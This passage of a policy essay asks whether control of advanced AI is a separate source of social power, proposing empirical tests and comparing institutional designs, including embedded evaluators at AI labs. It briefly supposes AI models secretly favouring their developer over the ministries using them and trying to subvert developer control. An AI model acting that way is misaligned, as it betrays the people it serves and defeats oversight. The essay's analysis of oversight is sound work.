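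Separate organization is the easiest to test deliberately. A ministry could give its models tasks in which the ministry's interests conflict with the developer's, such as choosing between the developer and a competitor for a contract. If the models still favored the developer after the ministry tried to retrain them, that would be evidence of the kind of control a fifth source requires. A model that only refused some tasks would show much weaker control.

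### Disputes that a developer wins

A developer's win over a government is evidence for a fifth source only if the developer could not have won without its control of AI. Suppose a developer refuses to renew a finance ministry's contract until the government drops a surveillance law. The government is richer, its courts would back it and voters like the law, but it gives in because no other model can do the ministry's work. This would be evidence for a fifth source, but it would not be conclusive, because a company with a monopoly on an important medicine might also be able to make the government give in. Monopoly would be a weaker explanation if the developer won by directing the models already at work in the ministry.

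An actor can also get what it wants without overcoming any opposition. *Power and Luck* (Lukes and Haglund 2005) discusses the political theorist Brian Barry's distinction between luck, which is the probability of getting what you want without trying, and power, which depends on how much opposition you can overcome. If Mexico's interests coincide with those of the United States more closely than Costa Rica's do, that makes Mexico luckier than Costa Rica but no more powerful. Likewise, a developer that wants light regulation is lucky if the president already opposes regulation.

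Researchers would have to record the disputes that developers lose as well. Otherwise, a few famous wins could hide a long list of failures.

### What a seizure would show

A seized laboratory might fall behind just because its new managers ran it badly, which could also happen to a steel mill. The failure would be more informative if the former staff moved to another laboratory and it then took the lead, because the capability would have moved with an organized group of people. If the seized laboratory kept up by using its models to do the research, that would count against a fifth source of social power.

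The choice of measure could also decide the result. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) finds that on bounded measures, such as success rates, which cannot exceed 100 percent, the gap between the leading developers and those with smaller budgets first widens and then narrows. On other measures, heavy investment keeps the leaders ahead. A comparison of success rates six months after a seizure might therefore show a growing gap that would later have narrowed anyway. Both sides should agree on the measure and the date before comparing results.

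### Whether AI rank predicts who wins

To test whether AI rank matters, researchers could record each side's wealth, armed force, legal authority, following and AI rank in a set of disputes among companies and governments. They could then build two statistical models, one with AI rank and one without, and compare how well each predicts the outcomes of disputes not used to build them.

*Prediction, Proxies, and Power* (Carroll and Kenkel 2019) found that the standard measure of relative military power was barely better than random guessing at predicting how militarized disputes ended. The paper then used machine learning to build a new measure from the same data, and it did about ten times better. So if AI rank predicted nothing, control of AI might still be a source of power that the ranking measures badly.

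The opposite mistake is also possible if a study measures wealth and military strength poorly. Rich companies and strong states tend to have the best models, so AI rank may seem to matter when the effect comes from wealth or military strength.

Rankings also depend on who makes them. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) points out that whoever designs a benchmark decides which capabilities count and how heavily. Most organizations that produce the main evaluations have some tie to the systems they evaluate, through employment, funding or access.

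A developer whose AI rank changes quickly while its owner stays rich would allow a cleaner comparison. xAI led one ranking in July 2025 and then fell behind, while its owner remained very rich. If AI rank brings power by itself, xAI should have been able to get more from governments and customers that summer than a year later. Its lead may have been too short for the difference to show.

### Who gains, and along what lines

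Newcomers getting rich from AI would be weak evidence for a fifth source of power, because railroads and oil also made newcomers rich. Stronger evidence would be a young AI company gaining influence over policing in a country where it had no money, political office or followers.

*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the data that such tests need. It uses public documents from November 2022 to October 2026 to map relationships among about 9,700 organizations in the AI industry. The five best connected were Google, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. The first three were giants before the AI boom, so existing resources clearly helped, but OpenAI and Anthropic were not.

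Cen and colleagues conclude that concentration is rising even as more companies join the network. Two of their measures support this, including the share of relationships that the most active tenth of companies hold. But they also calculate how many equally active companies would produce the same concentration, and that number has risen, which suggests that concentration is falling. They weight all relationships equally, so a small software deal counts as much as Meta's $10 billion cloud contract with Google.

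Even a clear rise in concentration would be ambiguous without evidence of what caused it. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on supply-chain chokepoints, cites the economist Carl Shapiro's point that concentration can rise because efficient companies win customers.

The same map offers initial evidence about boundaries. An algorithm sorted the organizations into communities whose members share many neighbors. One contains OpenAI, Microsoft, AMD, Oracle and SoftBank. Another contains Anthropic, Amazon, Salesforce, Palantir and American federal agencies. Cen and colleagues observe that the largest communities follow familiar geopolitical and product lines, as one would expect if AI is a technique. The boundaries are also loose, since about 55 percent of relationships cross them.

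However, a map of contracts and investments does not show who directs the models. *Power and Leadership* has a more suitable format, a list of who holds political, military, economic and ideological power over each group in a society. In its example of a military dictatorship, the ruler holds political, economic and ideological power over the citizens, and the soldiers hold military power over them.

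A list of who holds each of the four kinds of power over a group could include a fifth entry for whoever can change how the group's AI models behave. If a ministry controls its own copy of a model, the fifth entry is the minister, who is already listed under political power, so it adds nothing. It does add something if the entry is a developer that holds none of the other four kinds of power over the ministry. If the same developer were also the fifth entry for armies, hospitals and companies in several countries, these entries would show a network that the other four miss.

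### The AI Power Disparity Index

In *The AI Power Disparity Index* (2025), Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues propose an instrument for tracking how AI changes the distribution of power. The paper offers a design and no measurements yet. For each pair of actors, the index would record:

- the resources that one actor can use on the other;
- the means by which it can use them;
- which of the other's actions it can affect;
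- how much it can change the probability of each action;
- what it costs one side to apply pressure and the other to comply or refuse.

Experts from companies, universities, governments and civil society would choose the indicators through repeated rounds of surveys and interviews. Kim and colleagues warn against treating power as a single number or equating it with resources such as money.

In an invented example, a developer wants a health ministry to cancel an audit. The developer's resource is a model that the ministry can't easily replace, and its means is a threat to withdraw the model. The threat raises the probability of cancellation from 10 to 40 percent. If the developer carried out the threat, it would lose some revenue, and the ministry would face several months of disruption. A record like this would be very useful for the test of effects on events, especially if researchers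 updated it every year.

But the index would not show whether the developer's influence came from its model or its money. Kim and colleagues list finances, data, compute, expertise and capable models together as resources of the technology sector. Their starting categories also put Nvidia, OpenAI and small startups in one group, although they say the final version could split it. The index covers only power that someone exercises over someone else, so it leaves out capabilities a developer holds in reserve.

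The index would be more useful for this question if it paired each leading developer with an equally rich company that had no leading model. If both could move the ministry from 10 to 40 percent, control of AI would have added nothing to the developer's influence.

*Measuring What Matters* (Mushkani, 2025) reports pilot results for an AI Pluralism Index, which rates how far the people AI affects can shape its objectives, data practices, safeguards and deployment. A low score would suggest that a developer makes these choices alone, but it would not show whether they give the developer power inside other organizations, such as armies or ministries.

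### How much one observation should change

Bayes' rule tells people how far to change their minds once they have put numbers on their expectations. All the numbers in this example are invented. Someone gives a probability of 20 percent to the claim that control of AI is a fifth source. If the claim is true, they think there is a 0.6 probability that a developer will win a dispute like the one over the surveillance law by 2030. If it is false, they put the probability at 0.2, because an ordinary monopolist might also win one. After seeing such a win, their new probability for the claim is

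(0.20 × 0.6) / (0.20 × 0.6 + 0.80 × 0.2) = 0.12 / 0.28 ≈ 43 percent

A single win more than doubles the probability that control of advanced AI is a fifth source of social power, but keeps it below 50 percent. If 2030 passes without a win, the probability falls to 0.08 / 0.72, or about 11 percent. An observation that is equally probable whether or not the claim is true, such as AI companies growing rich, leaves the probability at 20 percent.

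A second win with the same probabilities would raise the estimate from 43 percent to 69 percent, but only if it were independent of the first. Two ministries that gave in to the same developer in the same month, for the same reason, would be closer to one observation than two.

Evidence can also change two people's estimates without bringing them much closer. Someone who began at 60 percent and agreed about the other numbers would move to 82 percent after the first win. The gap between the two people would shrink only from 40 percentage points to 39.

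Real disagreements about AI have been about as hard to resolve. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports on 22 people who spent eight weeks looking for questions that would change their minds about whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. One group put the probability at 20 percent and the other at 0.12 percent. One of the best questions that would resolve by 2030 was likely to close only about 5 percent of that gap. Questions about AI's near-term economic effects, which people often argue about, were not among the strong ones.

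Choosing questions carefully seems to help. In a small study by the Forecasting Research Institute, questions drawn from structured interviews with experts were on average nine times more informative about the risk of extinction than popular AI questions on forecasting sites. Only eight forecasters took part, so the exact figure means little.

### Why the evidence may be hard to get

The most obvious problem is the lack of cases. Only a few companies have had a leading model, and no government has seized one of those companies. Research on nuclear threats had more than 200 cases, and its main result still depended on a difference of about six cases. Five wins for AI developers would be a useful sign, but too few for much statistical analysis.

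Secrecy makes the shortage worse. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that many of the most informative signs of automated AI research are proprietary, including how many experiments a laboratory runs and how much of its code AI agents write. Outsiders would need these figures to judge whether a seized laboratory could operate without its staff. Cen and colleagues could not include private deals, and about 80 percent of the relationships they recorded in a given month appeared in only one document. If a developer pressured a minister, both would probably keep it secret.

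AI also changes faster than people measure it. The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, calculates that quality-adjusted prices for language models fell by nearly 80 percent, or about fivefold, between January 2024 and April 2026. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of achieving a given benchmark score falls 13-fold each year, which would imply a fall of more than 300-fold over the same period. The two figures measure different things, but anyone who wants to hold AI capability constant has to choose one.

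Country-level indexes lag even further behind. *Who Can Change Course?* (2026) used data available in October 2026 and had to rely on a 2023 observation from the International Monetary Fund and 2024 scores from the OECD. Both predate many of the relevant AI deployments.

Power is hardest to observe when nobody resists it. A government might never propose a law because it expects the developer that runs its tax system to object. There would be no dispute, so a researcher who counted disputes would find no sign of power. Lukes and Haglund argue that power is most effective when it is least visible, and they criticize the political scientist Keith Dowding for attributing too much to luck. Dowding thinks business owners often get what they want without acting, because of how society works. Lukes and Haglund answer that politicians depend on business for jobs and investment, so owners can constrain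 them simply by running their businesses as usual.

A claim that someone has power needs evidence, since people can lose out without anyone having caused it. Researchers could look for hidden influence by comparing governments that depend on a single developer with similar governments that could easily switch. If the dependent governments propose fewer laws that the developer dislikes, and their officials mention the risk of losing access in drafts and emails, the developer's power is probably the reason. Researchers would then have to work out whether that power came from control of the model or from an ordinary monopoly.

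## How institutions would differ if AI control were a separate power

Legislators have to write rules for AI before anyone can collect such evidence, and how they classify AI affects which rules they consider. If AI is a technique like writing, it needs no institution of its own. A medicines agency can judge a model that diagnoses patients, and a bank regulator can judge one that approves loans. If control of advanced AI is a separate source of power, those regulators could miss it, because each sees only one sector while a developer may direct models in all of them. Some office would then have to oversee the developer itself.

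### What each answer calls for

Two other possible answers are that AI is mainly an extension of the state, which would call for limits on governments, or mainly a form of capital, which would call for limits on owners. The table reconstructs the institutional design that would follow from each answer alone, though real countries would mix them.

| | Technique | State capacity | Capital | Separate power |
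|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who grants permission | The regulator of each sector, for each use | The legislature, for each government use | Nobody in general, though competition authorities approve mergers | An AI authority, for training and releasing the most capable models |
| Who inspects | The same sector regulators | Public auditors and legislative committees | Competition and financial supervisors | The authority's own resident inspectors |
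| Who can suspend | The sector regulator, for that use only | A court or the legislature | A court, after a competition case | The authority, with appeal to a court |
| Who appoints these people | The government, as now | The legislature, so that the government does not choose its own auditors | The government, as now | Several bodies, for long and staggered terms |

Someone who is sure that control of AI is a fifth source of social power could still want elected leaders, rather than an independent authority, to run it. Mann treats military power as separate from political power, but democracies put the army under elected leaders and let the legislature control its budget. However, elected leaders who also controlled AI would have the best models as well as the army and the police, which is a good reason to prefer an independent authority.

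### Central banks and Sun Yat-sen's two extra branches

Central banks show that a function can have its own institution without being a separate source of power. Mann counts money under economic power. Governments made central banks independent because leaders facing an election are tempted to cut interest rates, which helps employment now and raises inflation later.

In May 1997 the British government let the Bank of England set interest rates. The government still chooses the inflation target, a committee of nine decides how to reach it, and the Treasury can take the decision back in an extreme economic emergency. An AI authority could work similarly. A legislature would decide what models must not do, and the authority would decide whether a particular model meets that standard. But a central bank has one main target, which statisticians measure every month. An AI authority would have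 to weigh security, competition and civil liberties, with no agreed measure for any of them, so voters would find it much harder to tell whether it was doing its job.

Independence also depends on who can dismiss the people in charge. Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, removed three central bank governors between July 2019 and March 2021. The last had been in office for less than five months and had just raised interest rates.

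In 1906 the Chinese revolutionary leader Sun Yat-sen went further and proposed adding two branches of government to the usual legislature, executive and judiciary. An examination branch would select officials by competitive tests, because Sun had seen American politicians hand out offices to their supporters. A control branch would investigate and impeach officials, a job he did not trust legislatures to do fairly. Both ideas came from imperial China's examinations and censorate. The Republic of China's 1947 constitution set up all five branches, and Taiwan still has them.

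The examination branch is the better precedent for AI. Leaders who pick their own officials can pick loyal ones, and they could pick AI models the same way. A modern examination branch could test every model a ministry wants to use and reject any that favored its developer or the ruling party.

Taiwan's experience also shows that establishing a separate branch in a constitution doesn't guarantee that it will be independent or even have members. During decades of one-party rule, the same party controlled all five branches. From 2005 to 2008, the control branch had no members because an opposition majority in the legislature refused to vote on the president's nominees.

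### Checks among four actors

*The Digital Gorilla* has the most developed design of those that start from a new classification. It lists ways its four actors (people, the state, enterprises and AI) can check one another, some of which follow.

| Who checks | People | The state | Enterprises | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | Voting, protest | Strikes, lawsuits, buying elsewhere | Refusing to adopt it |
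| The state | Law enforcement, surveillance | – | Antitrust, taxes, control of procurement | Bans, export controls, nationalization, kill switches |
| Enterprises | Pricing, product design | Lobbying, private ownership of infrastructure | – | Ownership, control of training data, limits on capability |
| AI | Manipulating choices, eroding attention | Outpacing regulation, spreading misinformation | Disrupting markets, displacing labor | – |

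The last row is odd because misinformation and eroded attention are harms that nobody designing a constitution would want to preserve, whereas voting and antitrust protect somebody against abuse. The table works better as a list of pressures than as a system of checks and balances. It also doesn't show which check prevails when two conflict, as when a state threatens to nationalize a company that is using its ownership to limit a model.

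The article's institutional proposals are more practical. Borrowing from James Madison, one of the main designers of the American constitution, it divides them into two layers. The distributed layer would have:

- impact assessments that let a community refuse an AI system, much as some communities can reject a building project;
- open-source, public and private AI development in competition with one another;
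- a human override wherever the stakes are high;
- expiry dates on any authority that people delegate to AI.

The central layer would have:

- a legal duty on organizations that deploy AI to act in the interest of the people it affects;
- independent oversight bodies that can demand documents and impose penalties;
- a ban on AI decisions in areas such as criminal sentencing and asylum;
- public AI infrastructure, so that governments and citizens do not depend entirely on companies.

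None of these eight measures requires AI to be an actor. A human override makes just as much sense for an unreliable tool, and public infrastructure is a standard response to private monopoly. The proposals therefore depend on the article's premise much less than its title suggests, and someone who doubts the premise can still support them.

### Proposals for a single authority

Other proposals give more functions to a single body. In September 2023 the American senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a framework for an independent body that would license developers of sophisticated general-purpose models. To keep a license, a developer would have to test models before release and report harmful incidents. The body could audit applicants, and conflict-of-interest rules would cover its staff. This is close to the last column of the first table, although the senators did not base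 their framework on a theory of social power.

Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis went much further the same year in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, which proposes a consortium of governments as the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Member states would ban everyone else from developing it, share the benefits and leave narrower AI unrestricted. The paper does not discuss whether governments would agree to this, including those of the United States and China, which would have to give up their own leading developers.

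### Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

Existing arrangements in 2026 are far more modest. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that outside evaluators work permanently inside the leading AI companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) adds that companies signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence promised to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

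In October, Anthropic gave six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as its own risk teams. Сизов (2026) describes fairly generous terms in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. Anthropic cannot veto publication. It can require redactions only in narrow, predefined categories, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture, and METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified.

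Redactions can still remove much of the evidence from a report. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out under broader terms, which let Anthropic redact any nonpublic information. METR freely stated its overall conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative because, it said, the information could help other developers move faster. As a result, readers can't check most of the reasons for METR's conclusions.

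OpenAI followed in November with four assessors, introduced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months looking for signs that models try to subvert their developer's control. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work.

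Apollo's publication terms, which Mowshowitz quotes, are a compromise. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but it can't request a redaction solely because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access". In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx points out that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee not on an approved list. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to talk to other employees,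 that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

Amodei and Anthropic compare the arrangement to bank supervision, in which government examiners work inside the largest banks. Julie Andersen Hill, a banking law expert at the University of Wyoming, rejects the comparison in 凤凰网's *Anthropic提议引入“银行式监管”，专家：评估员无权叫停AI* (2026). Bank supervisors can order a bank to stop a line of business, limit its growth, force out managers and in extreme cases close it, whereas AI evaluators can only investigate and report. Hill thinks evaluators resemble an internal compliance department if the company picks them, controls what they see and may ignore their findings.

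She seems right about the difference in power. The evaluators carry out the inspections that the separate-power design calls for, but they have no power to suspend anything, and the companies appoint them. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that both companies also sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared leaks to rivals. Funding is another weakness. Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) reports that Anthropic pays one of its evaluators, the consulting firm Accenture, and admits that pooled or government funding would be better.

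A report that a company can't block still has some value. Albert Ziegler, whose team at the security company XBOW tests unreleased models, said in the same story that evaluators have no veto but can force a company to make an informed decision. However, Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that evaluations "may not amount to much" if their findings have little influence on the company's decisions.

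### When a government wants a model that its developer refuses

A defense ministry might want a model for autonomous weapons and for analyzing data about its country's citizens, and the developer might refuse, as Anthropic refused the Pentagon. Each institutional design would have a different party decide whether the ministry can use the model for these purposes.

If AI is a technique, the ordinary laws on weapons and surveillance determine what the ministry may do, and the developer may refuse to sell. If it refuses, the ministry buys a different model. This works well as long as a comparable model is available.

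If AI is state capacity, the legislature decides how it may be used. Once the legislature has authorized a use, the developer's objection carries no special weight, and a law could compel the company to supply the model. Supporters of this design would add that citizens should not have to rely on a company's scruples to protect them from mass surveillance.

If AI is capital, the company that owns it decides who can use it until a court or regulator finds that the company has a monopoly. The usual remedy is then to make the company serve every paying customer on equal terms. That would help hospitals and small businesses, but it could also take away the company's right to refuse the ministry.

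If control of AI is a separate power, the AI authority decides after hearing both sides, and a court can review the decision. An authority with its own inspectors could answer the factual half of the dispute, which is whether a model is reliable enough to select targets. In the Anthropic case, the courts ruled on retaliation and on the meaning of "supply chain risk", and nobody neutral had to answer that question. The other half, whether a government should be allowed to analyze its citizens' data on a large scale, depends on what kind of country people want, and unelected experts have no better claim to answer it than anyone else.

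The specific proposals do less well. *The Digital Gorilla* would let a legislature add targeting to its list of banned decisions, but otherwise the ministry and the developer could each block the other. Blumenthal and Hawley's body would supervise developers, so it could restrain a reckless company but not a demanding government. Under MAGIC, there would be no private developer to refuse one government's demand, which would presumably go to the other member states.

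### Objections to a new branch

An authority that could stop any developer would hold much of the power it was supposed to check. Stead and Hobbs note that someone could seize control of AI systems almost instantly through policy, force or coercion. With such an authority in place, a would-be autocrat would need to take over only one office instead of subduing several companies. *The Digital Gorilla* similarly warns that too much centralization creates single points of failure. One safeguard is to let the authority stop models but never train or run them, whereas MAGIC would do both. This would be safer because the power to refuse is much less dangerous than the power to direct.

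Capture is a more likely failure. People who understand the most capable models mostly work for the companies that make them, so the authority would have to recruit from those companies and would lose staff back to them. Hill concedes that even bank supervisors, despite their powers, have missed major failures and been criticized for being too close to the banks. Supervision is also expensive, which favors large companies over small rivals. An AI authority could therefore protect the lead of the companies it was created to restrain.

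A new branch might also come too late. Four decades passed between Sun's proposal and the constitution that adopted it. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and it became law in 2024. OpenAI released ChatGPT in the meantime, and legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models to a draft that had barely considered them. A country that waited for proof that AI control is a fifth source of power might not set up the new branch until a developer had become hard to overrule.

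The opposite risk is building a large bureaucracy for a problem that never appears. *The Digital Gorilla* calls one version of this "governance theater", in which committees multiply and decisions stall.

### Which checks are worth having anyway

Legal systems often manage without a settled classification. American law treats Bitcoin as property for tax purposes and as a commodity when regulators police its markets, and people still pay tax on it despite the inconsistency.

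Several checks on AI make sense under all four answers. Inspectors whom the company neither chooses nor pays would help a sector regulator, a parliament, a competition authority and an AI authority alike. A rule that a ministry must be able to test its models for hidden loyalties and switch to a second supplier would also help all four. Expiry dates on government uses of AI cause little disruption if a use turns out to be harmless, because the legislature can renew it.

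Other measures depend much more on whether AI control is a separate power. Authority to suspend training across the industry is hard to justify if AI is a technique, since any harm would come from particular uses. A duty to serve all customers suits a monopoly but could be disastrous if models need close control.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how the two groups differ. Suppose a full AI authority would do a country 15 units of harm through delay and risk of capture, and would prevent 50 units of harm if control of AI is a separate power but none otherwise. If the probability of a separate power is 20 percent, the expected benefit is 0.20 × 50 = 10 units, which is less than the harm. At 43 percent, the estimate in the earlier example after one clear win by a developer, the expected benefit is 21.5 units and the authority is worth building. The break-even point is 30 percent. Independent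 inspection that did 2 units of harm and prevented 5, whether or not control of AI is a separate power, would be worth having at any probability.

*The Digital Gorilla* suggests defining in advance the conditions that call for intervention, to avoid waiting too long. A legislature could set up a small inspectorate now and specify in the same law what evidence would give it the power to suspend training. One trigger might be a finding, most likely by the inspectors themselves, that a developer's models had favored the developer when used in several ministries.
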